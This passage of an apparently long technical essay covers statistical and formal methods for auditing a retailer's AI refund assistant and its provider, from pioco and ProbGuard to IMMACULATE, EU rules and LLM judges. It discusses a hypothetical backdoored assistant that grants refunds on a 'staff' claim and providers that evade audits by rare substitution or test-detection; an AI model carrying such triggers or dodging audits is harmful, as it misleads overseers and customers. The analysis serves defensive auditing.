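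A year later, Younes's *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* worked through an example. A system starts in state 0 and switches to state 1 after a random time that averages 100 units. The specification requires a switch within 100 units with probability at least 0.9. The true probability is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, but the checker has only 100 traces to go on, 63 of which satisfy the property. If the true probability were 0.9, a sample would have 63 or fewer successes about five times in ten trillion, which is the p-value for answering that the property does not hold. The p-value for the opposite answer is almost 1, so the checker answers that the property does not hold.

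Younes also corrected how the algorithm chooses its answer. Sen and colleagues compare the observed proportion with the limit. This rule relies on an approximation to the binomial distribution and sometimes selects the answer with the larger p-value. For example, if at least 1% of traces must satisfy ψ and 5 of 501 observed traces do, their algorithm returns "does not hold" with a p-value of 0.614, although "holds" has a p-value of 0.562. Younes calculates both p-values and gives the answer with the smaller one.

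Rule 3, which allows the assistant to refuse at most 2% of valid requests, suits the same calculation. Suppose the retailer's staff have gone through the logs and found 500 requests that were valid. An assistant exactly at the limit would refuse ten of them on average. The binomial distribution gives these p-values for four possible counts:

| Refusals among 500 valid requests | p-value for "rule 3 holds" | p-value for "rule 3 is broken" |
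|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.8%) | 0.028 | 0.990 |
| 10 (2.0%) | 0.583 | 0.543 |
| 12 (2.4%) | 0.793 | 0.302 |
| 20 (4.0%) | 0.999 | 0.003 |

Twenty refusals are good evidence that the assistant exceeds the limit, since one that kept to it would produce at least that many in at most about three samples in a thousand. Twelve refusals are also above 2%, but an assistant exactly at the limit would refuse at least twelve in 30% of samples, so the retailer would have little basis for a complaint. With ten refusals the two methods disagree, and neither answer is worth acting on. Sen and colleagues' comparison gives "holds" because the proportion is exactly 2%, while Younes's gives "broken" because 0.543 is smaller than 0.583.

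The retailer would decide beforehand how small a p-value it requires. If it chooses 0.05, four or fewer refusals support compliance, sixteen or more support a breach, and any number in between means "don't know".

This calculation works even if the assistant refuses some kinds of request more often than others. If it refuses 1% of short messages and 5% of long ones, a request drawn at random from the traffic still has one overall probability of refusal, and rule 3 limits that probability. But the requests must be independent. If the order database fails for an afternoon and the assistant turns away fifteen customers in a row, those refusals share a single cause, but the binomial formula would count them as fifteen separate pieces of evidence. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such bounds from dependent traces as an open problem for AI agents.

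A checker who can generate new runs on demand should do so, as Younes himself advises, because the earlier method then gives full control over the risk of a wrong answer. This also works when the system contains a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used a language model to run one agent in a simulated population and estimated the share of "happy" agents at each of 60 steps. Twenty runs were enough for 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1. Those runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the version without a language model. A retailer could run scripted customers through the refund assistant in the same way, but it would learn the refusal rate for its scripts rather than for its real customers.

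### Probabilities within a conversation

Some rules require a probability to hold at points during a run. In an example from Sen and colleagues, a robot must cross a grid in time with probability at least 0.9, and at every point on the way it must have at least an even chance of contacting its base soon. A retailer might similarly require that, in at least 90% of conversations, the customer always has at least an even chance of getting a decision in the next reply.

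Judging a trace against such a rule requires the inner probability at each state along it. Sen and colleagues estimate this from all the recorded traces that pass through the same state. Because this estimate can lead to misjudged traces, they leave a margin around the outer limit. If the limit is 0.9 and the inner judgements are wrong at most 5% of the time, the algorithm returns "holds" only when more than 90.5% of traces appear to satisfy the rule, and "does not hold" only when fewer than 85.5% do. Otherwise it returns "don't know". Traces that it cannot judge count as failures when it tests for "holds" and as successes when it tests for "does not hold".

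Younes found a mistake in this step. The margin depends on how often the inner judgements are wrong, but Sen and colleagues used the p-value, which does not measure this error rate. Younes instead tests the inner property with a small zone around its limit in which either answer is acceptable. Outside the zone, he can bound the risk of error and use that bound in the outer test.

### An ioco with probabilities

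Checking one probability at a time is enough for a retailer with three rules, but a full specification of behaviour needs a relation between whole systems, like ioco. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015) define such a relation, called pioco, in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*.

Their models are transition systems with probabilities on the transitions. When an input arrives, the system draws its next state at random. When it produces an output, it draws the output and the next state together. Some choices have no probabilities, either because the specification's writer cannot know how likely they are, such as whether a customer will ask for a refund, or because the writer may deliberately leave the implementer free to choose between several behaviours. A scheduler makes these choices. Based on the run so far, it either selects the next transition, possibly at random, or stops the run.

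Once the scheduler is fixed, the only remaining choices are random, so the probability of each path through the system is the product of the probabilities along it. The probability of a trace is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that produce it. In Gerhold and Stoelinga's example, two paths with probability 1/8 each produce the trace *a? · b!*, which therefore has probability 1/4. The probabilities of all traces under one scheduler form a trace distribution.

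A limit such as rule 3 can be written with open choices. Suppose that, after a valid order number, the specification offers four options:

- always confirm
- always hand over
- refuse with probability 0.02 and otherwise confirm
- refuse with probability 0.02 and otherwise hand over

A scheduler may mix these in any proportion. The mixtures cover every split of replies among confirmations, handovers and refusals with at most 2% refusals.

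The definition of pioco follows ioco closely, with trace distributions in place of traces. Let *H* be a trace distribution of the specification *s* that stops after *k* steps. The output continuations of *H* in a system are all the trace distributions of that system that agree with *H* for *k* steps and then add one more step, which must be an output or δ. Write outcont(*H*, *i*) for the continuations in the implementation and outcont(*H*, *s*) for those in the specification. Then

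*i* **pioco** *s* if and only if, for every *k* and every such *H*, outcont(*H*, *i*) ⊆ outcont(*H*, *s*).

Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that pioco and ioco coincide for systems without probabilities. They also prove that if the specification, like the implementation, accepts every input in every state, pioco holds exactly when every trace distribution of the implementation is also a trace distribution of the specification.

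Suppose two refund assistants, A and B, always ask for the order number and wait for it. After a valid number, A confirms 99% of refunds and refuses 1%, while B confirms 60% and refuses 40%. Both conform under ioco, because each has the output set {*confirm!*, *refuse!*} at this point and the specification allows both.

For pioco, let *H* give probability 1 to the trace *request? · ask! · number?*. Assistant A continues it with a confirmation 99% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time. The specification can match this by choosing "always confirm" half the time and "refuse with probability 0.02 and otherwise confirm" the other half. Assistant B does not conform, because its continuation contains a refusal with probability 0.4 and no mixture of the four options refuses with probability above 0.02.

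By the same definition, an assistant that refuses 2.01% of valid requests fails and one that refuses 1.99% passes. A tester needs a rule for deciding from a limited number of runs. Gerhold and Stoelinga supply two verdicts, and the system must pass both. The tester runs a test *m* times, resetting the system before each run, and records traces of length *k*. The output verdict is "fail" if any trace contains an output, or a silence, that the specification does not allow at that point. The statistical verdict compares how often each trace occurred with the frequencies expected under a scheduler for the specification.

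Gerhold and Stoelinga illustrate the statistical verdict with 100 tosses of a fair coin. At a significance level of 0.05, they accept a sample if the share of heads is within 0.1 of one half. A sample with 42 heads and 58 tails passes, while one with 38 heads and 62 tails fails. If the specification leaves choices open, a sample passes if at least one way of settling them would make it unsurprising. A music player on shuffle shows why they need both verdicts. A player that starts the same song nearly every time passes the output verdict because it never plays anything outside the list, but it fails the statistical verdict because its frequencies are far from equal.

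The difficulty with "never" returns in the output verdict. If the specification gives *confirm!* zero probability before the customer provides a number, the assistant fails after one premature confirmation, as it would under ioco. A retailer willing to accept one in 10,000 has to specify that a premature *confirm!* is allowed with a probability of up to 0.0001. pioco makes this possible, but someone at the retailer has to approve a rate at which the assistant may give money away by mistake.

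### Conversations that do not repeat

All these methods depend on repeated observations. Sen and colleagues say explicitly that the checker must be able to identify each state that matters, and that the sample must contain enough traces that pass through it. Their algorithm then treats the rest of every trace after state *s* as a sample from the same distribution, however the system reached *s*. As Younes observes, this is correct only for a Markov chain, a system whose future depends only on its present state. Without that assumption, the checker can pool only traces that are identical up to that point, and in the worst case there is just one such trace.

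A language model does satisfy the Markov assumption, but it has too many states for this to help. Zekri and colleagues show that a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in the window. There are on the order of *T* to the power *K* of them. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they put the number of transitions with non-zero probability at about 10⁹⁶³², against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Newer models have much longer windows, and so many more states. A retailer that records whole conversations can easily identify each state, because it is the text so far (provided the service keeps no memory elsewhere), but the retailer will almost never see the same state twice.

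The start of a conversation is an exception, because every conversation begins with the same instructions and no earlier messages. Whole conversations are therefore repeated samples from one starting point, with customers' behaviour as part of the randomness. That is enough for rule 3, so the calculation with 500 requests still holds. It is also enough for estimating a violation rate for rule 1 or rule 2, as long as the retailer counts violations over complete conversations.

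Rules about probabilities within a conversation are much harder to check. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the chance of refusal is at most 2% after one particular exchange, and it has only one trace with that history. If the assistant did not refuse, the p-value for "holds" is 0.98, which is no evidence that the rule holds. If the assistant did refuse, the p-value for "broken" is 0.02, which is low enough to suggest a violation in a single test but not when the retailer tests 1,000 histories. An assistant exactly at the limit after every one of them would produce about twenty such results.

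How well pioco works depends largely on who writes the inputs. A tester can send the same customer messages, word for word, in 1,000 fresh conversations. The model's replies will differ in wording, so the histories diverge after the first reply, but the tester only has to count label sequences such as *request? · ask! · number? · refuse!*. These sequences are a proper sample, so the statistical verdict applies to that script. Passive checking has no script. A thousand customers who ask for refunds supply the same label, *request?*, in a thousand different wordings, so no two conversations are runs of the same test, and the model may respond to each wording with different probabilities.

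### Grouping histories into classes

The usual reply is that the checker can ignore the exact text and treat histories as the same state if they agree on the few facts the decision should depend on. For a refund, these facts might include whether the customer has asked for money back and whether the assistant has a valid order number. States defined this way recur thousands of times a day.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds a monitor for agents on this principle. Experts in the field choose a list of yes-or-no predicates, and the answers for a concrete situation form its abstract state. The program counts how often each abstract state follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. In the paper's example of a household robot, 31 of the 184 steps recorded from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being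 on, so that transition's probability is 16.85%. While the agent works, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

A transition may be possible even if it is missing from the recorded runs, so Wang and Wei add a small constant to the count of every transition that the experts consider feasible. This makes almost no difference for common transitions, but it can determine the answer for rare violations. Suppose the refund assistant replied 2,000 times to customers without an order number and never confirmed a refund. With four possible outputs and a constant of 1, the estimated probability of a premature confirmation is 1/2,004, or about 0.05%. With a constant of 0.1, the same log gives an estimate of about 0.005%.

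Their monitor worked well on simulated household tasks. When it prompted the agent again after a warning, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37% and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. This is evidence that coarse classes can carry useful information about risk. It is weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because a warning system only needs a probability that drops before unsafe behaviour starts. A retailer needs an accurate probability to accuse its provider of exceeding a 2% limit.

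It is right only if the assistant behaves with the same probabilities after every history in a class. This assumption is stronger than the one a retailer needs to extend an ioco verdict to unseen wordings, which concerns only which outputs are possible. It can also fail badly in an ordinary case. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a refund without giving a number, 100 of them ask a second time, and ten ask a third time. The assistant never confirms the refund after a first or second request, but it does so for five of the ten customers who ask three times.

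In the five-state specification, all 1,110 requests lead to state 1, where the assistant must ask the customer about the order number. The pooled probability of a premature confirmation is 5/1,110, or about 0.45%. A Markov chain with this figure predicts that a customer willing to ask three times has a 1.3% chance of getting an unauthorised refund, but the rate in the log is 50%. More data would not correct this error, because it would only make the 0.45% estimate more precise. Wang and Wei analyse mathematically how many traces the learned chain needs, but their analysis covers the error from finite sampling, not the error from merging different histories.

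The retailer can fix this by splitting state 1 into classes by the number of requests so far. The third class then shows the problem immediately, but the evidence is only ten visits. Each further yes-or-no predicate can double the number of classes, so twenty predicates allow more than a million. With many classes, the retailer is back to states that hardly ever recur. Using fewer avoids this, but it averages over situations that the model treats differently.

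Advocates of grouping can answer that the assumption can be tested. The retailer can split any class in two, for example by separating first requests from repeated ones, short messages from long ones, or English from French, and compare the frequencies in the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it treats them as separate classes. But the retailer can test only the divisions it thinks of, and a language model may respond to other features of a message, such as a customer's claim to be a member of staff.

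## The case for evidence from the provider

Suppose the refund assistant has two versions. Version A always gets an order number before it confirms a refund. Version B does the same, except that it confirms immediately if the customer claims to work for the retailer. The retailer has a log of 10,000 conversations, and no customer in it makes this claim. Because language models sample their answers, neither version was certain to produce this log, but both had the same probability of producing it.

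The retailer therefore cannot tell from the log which version it has. Any method gives the same verdict on the same log, so one that clears version A also clears version B. This applies to a monitor built from an ioco specification, to pioco's statistical verdict and to any future method. A retailer that suspected version B before reading the log has no reason to suspect it less afterwards.

A longer log helps only if it contains the claim. If one customer in 100,000 makes it, a log of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The claim may also become more common later, for example if a customer finds that it works and posts it online. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes this situation with two probabilities for a trigger, a lower one during evaluation and a higher one in deployment. Evaluation therefore underestimates the average harm by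 the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the extra harm the trigger causes. If the claim goes from one conversation in 100,000 to one in 100, version B's violation rate rises a thousandfold, although the model has not changed.

In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) proves a related limit for models that may have trained on the test data. An evaluator who sees only the outputs on the test set can judge such a model accurately if and only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all the traffic. Customers' messages are too varied to meet this condition. A retailer can still estimate a violation rate from fresh conversations, which the model cannot have seen in training. But the limit applies if the retailer reuses the same test conversations every month with a provider that trains on its customers' data.

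### What the reply does not show

Some breaches can't be detected even from the conversations in which they occur. Providers usually charge by the token, and many charge for hidden reasoning that the model produces before its visible answer. Suppose the retailer receives a 200-token reply and a bill for 1,700 tokens. It can count the 200 visible tokens, but it can't tell from the reply whether the model produced 1,500 hidden tokens or 900. *IMMACULATE* treats this kind of overbilling as a more serious threat than a swapped model, which may change the text enough for a statistical test to detect.

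The problem gets worse when the retailer buys through a broker that chooses a provider for each call. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, point out that a broker can charge for an expensive model while using a cheaper one. The broker can also bill one genuine receipt twice and leave out another, and a customer who checks each receipt separately will find nothing wrong. If the contract says that the retailer pays only for tokens the named model generated, the retailer cannot check that term from its traffic.

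### How *IMMACULATE* audits a provider

Checking a response by rerunning the request on the same model is difficult because providers want to keep their weights secret and a second run may legitimately differ from the first. Graphics processors introduce small numerical differences from run to run, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. *IMMACULATE* therefore compares logits, the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens. To keep the weights private, it uses verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving to another party that a calculation was performed correctly without revealing private data.

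The procedure works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model at full numerical precision. The hash does not disclose the weights, but it commits the provider to that model.
2. The provider answers requests as usual. Each time the model selects a token or makes another discrete choice, the provider stores the logits behind it. It sends the customer the reply, the token count and a hash of the stored logits.
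3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Only after receiving a reply does the auditor reveal who it is and ask for a proof.
4. The provider runs the request through the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices as the original run. At each step, it measures the distance between the new logits and the stored ones.
5. The provider proves four things: that the stored logits lead to the choices it made, that the new logits come from the model it committed to, that the reply and token count match the choices, and that it has reported the distances correctly.
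6. The auditor flags the request if too many of the distances are large, since rounding alone seldom produces large ones.

A provider might try to store false logits that look closer to those of the promised model. *IMMACULATE* argues that this cannot benefit the provider, because computing better logits within the same budget would amount to running a better model.

The experiments used four open-weight models. With LLaMA3-70B running normally in 16-bit arithmetic, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which costs less to run, raised the share to 1.7%, and substituting an 8-billion-parameter model raised it to 11%. At thresholds meant to flag at most one in 100,000 honestly answered requests, the auditor caught 42% to 99% of requests answered by a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered in 8-bit arithmetic.

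Auditing can expose a provider that cheats often even if it detects only 1% of cheated requests. Suppose the provider cheats on a tenth of all requests. Each audited request then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. To protect honest providers, *IMMACULATE* rejects a provider only if at least four requests are flagged in a day's 3,000 audits. A provider cheating at this rate would be rejected on about a third of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month is around two in a million.

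Storing and hashing the data reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, but a large provider would need them for fewer than one request in 100,000.

These results rest on some generous assumptions. The prototype ran the calculation in a protected area of an ordinary processor instead of relying purely on cryptographic proofs, so the auditor has to trust the chip. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only thousands of requests and none of the honest ones raised an alarm. The paper proves that inflated token counts are a special case of model substitution but does not test them separately.

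The audit also assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. If the provider used 8-bit arithmetic on only one request in 1,000, an auditor with a 1% detection rate would flag about one audit in 100,000, which is no more than the false-alarm rate allows. If the provider switched models only for customers who claim to be staff, an auditor who never made that claim would never encounter the substitute. Random audits are also a sample, so the argument about versions A and B applies to them.

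### Correct execution and correct behaviour

A successful proof shows that the reply is consistent with the committed model, within the tolerance for rounding, but not that the model follows the refund rules. If the provider commits to version B and runs it faithfully, every proof will succeed, even when the assistant gives a refund to someone who merely claims to be staff.

The proof supports the other two approaches' assumption that one model produced the whole log. A retailer estimating a refusal rate from 500 requests can pool them with more confidence if audits throughout the month point to the same committed model.

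Attested hardware offers similar evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. In the scheme of Du and colleagues, the verifier first sends a fresh challenge. The hardware returns a signed statement that links the challenge to a fingerprint of the program, a description of the deployment and a signing key that never leaves the protected area. The program then uses this key to sign a record of each request, which contains the input, the output and fingerprints of the program's internal state before and after. Each record's starting state must match the previous record's final state, so the auditor can detect a gap in the sequence.

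*IMMACULATE* puts the overhead of this protection at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 processors. The protection works only on particular Nvidia hardware, and providers that use other chips, such as Google's, would need an expensive redesign. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

Signed records can add much less overhead if the auditor trusts the provider's account of what happened inside. With signed receipts alone, the prototype built by Du and colleagues ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput. It could also postpone cryptographic proofs until someone requested an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the protocol's delay during service from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

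All these methods require the provider's consent. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* notes that many auditing techniques assume internal access that hosted services don't offer, while others rely on the provider to report the model's identity accurately. A retailer with a large contract might negotiate for such evidence, but smaller customers would probably have to wait for a standard or a law.

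### What a standard asks for

In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published one such standard, a technical specification called *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. It replaces the occasional audit with automated checks that run on a schedule and after every new deployment. The organisation under audit translates each requirement into a metric with a threshold, decides how often to measure it and keeps the results. An outside auditor may verify these choices, but assesses the system using evidence the organisation supplies.

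The specification lists eight kinds of evidence for a system in operation, to be used where applicable. A retailer that buys access to a hosted model could collect only some of it.

| Evidence during operation | What the retailer could collect without the provider's help |
|---|---|
| Log files | Its own record of requests and responses |
| Loaded model weights | Nothing |
| Inference data | Inputs and outputs, but not intermediate data |
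| Performance metrics | Response times, errors and accuracy on its own traffic |
| Security certificates and logs | The certificate for its connection |
| Incident reports | Incidents it noticed or the provider published |
| Change logs | Published release notes |
| Configuration files | The settings it sends with each request |

For development and training, the list also includes training data samples, source code, test results and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Outsiders can get almost none of this, and the specification does not guarantee it to customers either. Bodies that assess conformity get test protocols, results and audit logs, while companies that operate the system get monitoring dashboards and alerts.

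ETSI provides for systems with several suppliers by allowing a company's own assessment to query a supplier's results automatically. The retailer's report on its refund assistant could therefore include the current conformity status of the provider's model. The retailer would then know whether the model had passed the provider's checks, though these may not cover refunds.

### What regulators can demand

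Regulators in the European Union can insist on more. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the provider complies with the Act when the information already requested is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

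The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators may be given access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the system's state during an interaction, which they may inspect and modify. They may also be given every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for a provider to recognise a test and behave better during it, which *IMMACULATE* assumes providers do not do.

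The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical dialogue with providers is its first choice, and that it can use formal powers when dialogue is not enough. These include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office has limited capacity; Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

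A retailer cannot use these powers itself. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the models' providers. But the channel is for violations of the AI Act, which has no rule about order numbers.

### Why inspectors still have to test

Defenders of direct and statistical checking can reply that many specifications concern only visible behaviour. All three of the retailer's rules do, and a logged reply that breaks rule 1 is a breach regardless of which model produced it or how faithfully the provider ran that model.

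ETSI itself gives an example that depends largely on visible behaviour. In it, an assistant summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies, and must not reveal personal data. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds such data, with a limit of 0.5%. The sample report gives 0.3% for one month and declares the system conformant. A customer could scan the outputs in the same way, but not the provider's internal logs.

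The statistical view would also improve that report, which does not state how many items the scanner examined. If it examined 1,000, a system exactly at the limit would score 0.3% or better about 26% of the time, so the pass would be weak evidence.

The argument about versions A and B also applies to the provider's own tests. The provider's engineers have the weights, but they too have tried only a finite number of conversations, and the two versions may agree on all of them. The weights would differ, but engineers cannot tell from reading them how the model will answer every possible customer. Bonifacio and Moura's procedure for checkers with full access is also impractical here, because a language model has far too many states.

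An inspector with the weights therefore still has to test the model, although the weights make testing easier. The inspector can run the model without the provider's knowledge and compute the exact probability of any particular reply. But the probability of a premature confirmation is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that counts as one, so in practice the inspector would estimate it by sampling and labelling replies.

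Evidence about code is more useful when the code is simple. Suppose the provider places a short program between the model and the customer, and the program blocks every confirmation until the customer has given an order number. An auditor could read the program and conclude that rule 1 holds for all conversations, provided that the program's labeller recognises every confirmation and every order number. Attested hardware could then show that the provider was running this program. But the retailer can get the same protection without the provider's help by using a proxy like Salva and Cao's, which checks each reply before forwarding it.

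## Can text be turned into the events a specification names?

The monitors described above depend on a labeller to turn the assistant's sentences into events such as *confirm!* and *handover!*. The labeller needs the conversation so far, because a single message is often ambiguous. "Yes, that's all done" confirms a refund if the customer has just asked for one, but not if the customer has just changed a delivery address.

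For the refund assistant, the hardest label is *confirm*. Suppose the customer has asked for a refund but has not yet given an order number. The retailer might define *confirm* broadly, to cover any reply with a sentence that commits the retailer to pay something, or narrowly, to cover only replies that as a whole approve the full refund without conditions.

| The assistant's reply | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
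|---|---|---|
| "Your refund of £40 is on its way." | *confirm* | *confirm* |
| "Send me the order number and I'll refund you in full." | *confirm* | no label |
| "We'll refund you if the parcel reaches us by Friday." | *confirm* | no label |
| "I've refunded the delivery charge. For the rest I need your order number." | *confirm* | no label |
| "Your refund is confirmed. Sorry, I can't do that without an order number." | *confirm* | no label |

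The two definitions give different results for four of the five replies, and therefore for whether the assistant broke rule 1. Neither is obviously right. Under the broad definition, the second reply counts as a violation, even though the assistant is doing what rule 1 is meant to make it do. The third reply is acceptable under the narrow definition, although the customer could reasonably hold the retailer to it.

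A premature confirmation permanently breaks rule 1, even if the model retracts it in the next reply. A retailer that wants to forgive quick corrections needs another label, *retract*, and a formula that allows a premature confirmation if a retraction follows within one reply.

Terms that describe the customer's messages need definitions too. An order number might be any eight-digit string, or only one that matches a real order. Rule 3 applies to valid requests, but the labeller cannot tell from the text alone whether a request is valid. Mistakes about which cases a rule covers also change the denominator of the rate the retailer calculates. Under the grading prompt in *SIGMA* (2026), a study of training models on behaviour documents, the grader first decides whether a clause applies to the exchange, and only then whether the response complies.

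Other fields have the same gap between ordinary language and checkable statements. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form.

### Language models as judges and as labellers

One way to avoid defining events is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask which rules the assistant broke. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Alamdari and colleagues compared it with their monitor, TRAC, which needs a language model only to assign the labels.

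The experiments used three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks, an agent plans deliveries of 20 packages. In TextWorld it cooks a meal, and in ScienceWorld it takes a measurement with a thermometer. Several language models acted as the agents. They received the rules with the task but still broke some. Many rules concerned order or timing. For example, one required the agent to deliver package 3 before package 2, and another allowed it to take a knife only if it would cut something within the next four steps.

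The researchers then audited the logs in four ways:

- A judge read the log and the rules in ordinary language.
- A judge also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A judge received the examples and a correct list of the propositions that were true at every step.
- A language model labelled the steps, and TRAC applied the rules, starting again after each definite verdict.

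Each method was scored over 40 runs with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real instances detected). The labeller combined with TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, this combination matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble both recognising events and following their order.

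Labelling accuracy was 98% or 99% in ScienceWorld and TextWorld, except for the smallest model, Qwen-7B, which scored 87% in TextWorld. In IPC-Trucks, all six models scored between 77% and 79%. Since models of very different sizes did about equally badly, the cause was probably the propositions or the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

These scores do not test whether the formulas captured what the rules meant, because the correct answers relied on the same formulas. Alamdari and colleagues produced those answers by running TRAC's monitor on perfect labels, which programs extracted from the state of each simulation. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose points by reading a rule differently from the formula. If a formula misrepresented its rule, TRAC would make the same mistake as the answer key and lose no points for it.

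It also does not show how well a labeller would handle conversations with customers. Loading a package is a definite action in a simulation, so a program can supply the right label, but no program can do that for a sentence like "We'll refund you if the parcel reaches us by Friday".

### How judges lose track of time

To isolate reasoning about time, Alamdari and colleagues also gave language models artificial logs whose steps were all trivial to label, such as a red oval beside a deer. The models had to decide whether a complete log satisfied a formula. Half the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple formula required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex one was a tree of such sequences with 16 possible paths.

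The researchers increased the distance between A and B from 1 step to 1,000, the number of rules from 1 to 20, and the number of objects described at each step. On the simple formula, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex formula, frontier models also became less accurate with distance. Accuracy followed the same pattern as the number of rules or objects increased. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the formula itself, did not reliably help.

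TRAC does not have this weakness if its labels are correct. But this advantage matters less for the refund assistant, which has only three rules and a deadline of three replies. A capable judge might handle such conversations well, especially as the auditing comparison used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor becomes more useful if the retailer joins months of a customer's conversations into one trace.

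Alamdari and colleagues also used the monitor to prevent violations. It sampled possible continuations for the next three steps and intervened when a violation looked likely. It could choose the best of five alternative outputs, remind the agent of the rule it might break, or take the next step from a copy of the model prompted only to obey the rules. At least one of these reduced violations for every combination of model and environment. If a retailer intervened like this, a labelling error would alter a customer's conversation as well as the report.

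### Errors in customer-service conversations

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance agents, which are much closer to the refund assistant. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. To know where the violations were, the researchers replaced some of the agent's instructions with versions that contradicted the real rules, so the agent broke those rules by following its instructions. For each turn, the judge had to identify the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

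| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three industries. The last two rows are encouraging for a retailer with a small budget, because training a poor judge on 1,400 examples from the airline setting made it detect more violations than GPT-5, including in the other two industries.

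The scoring for whole conversations is stricter than a retailer needs, because a judge failed if it named the wrong rule even once. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand and found that naming the wrong rule was the most common. Many of the others resembled the disputes over *confirm*. In one case the judge was too strict and flagged an agent for promising a link through "this call channel" instead of the customer's chosen channel, although the two were the same in that conversation. In other cases the judge was too lenient and accepted agents that kept talking when the rules required a transfer to a human, which would hide violations of rule 2.

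The detection rates may understate how often everyday errors would be caught, because Yang and colleagues deliberately kept violations that a language-model judge had missed. But an agent following a false instruction may break rules differently from one that makes a mistake.

### Reading actions instead of sentences

A retailer can avoid much of this difficulty if the assistant acts through software. Many assistants issue refunds by calling a tool, and a program can read the tool's name and arguments exactly. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a monitor that checks these calls. In their example, the rules require approval before a refund and limit the amount to $42. If an agent with approval proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call.

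Labelling errors almost disappear in this setting. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded traces in which agents broke customer-service procedures. Their monitor detected 75.1% of them, and correcting its most influential label would have raised the detection rate only to 75.4%. It missed the rest mainly because the written rules did not cover them. Its false-alarm rate on compliant traces was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models that produced them.

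However, this method covers only what the assistant does through tools. For another set of customer-service policies, Xiao and colleagues included the 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out rules that needed facts from a database. For the refund assistant, the method would record that money had moved but not that the assistant had promised a refund. The Air Canada case gives a retailer reason to monitor both payments and promises.

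Exact labels also do not show which violations matter. All three policies in that test forbade the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the traces that otherwise succeeded. When every rule was counted, it completed 0% of tasks without a violation in all four attempts. When this rule was excluded, it did so for 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the industry.

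### Behaviour documents in ordinary language

AI developers such as OpenAI (the Model Spec) and Anthropic (Claude's Constitution) have published their own specifications, most of them in ordinary prose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It divided the documents into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each, and used a language model to judge whether each response adhered to the statement.

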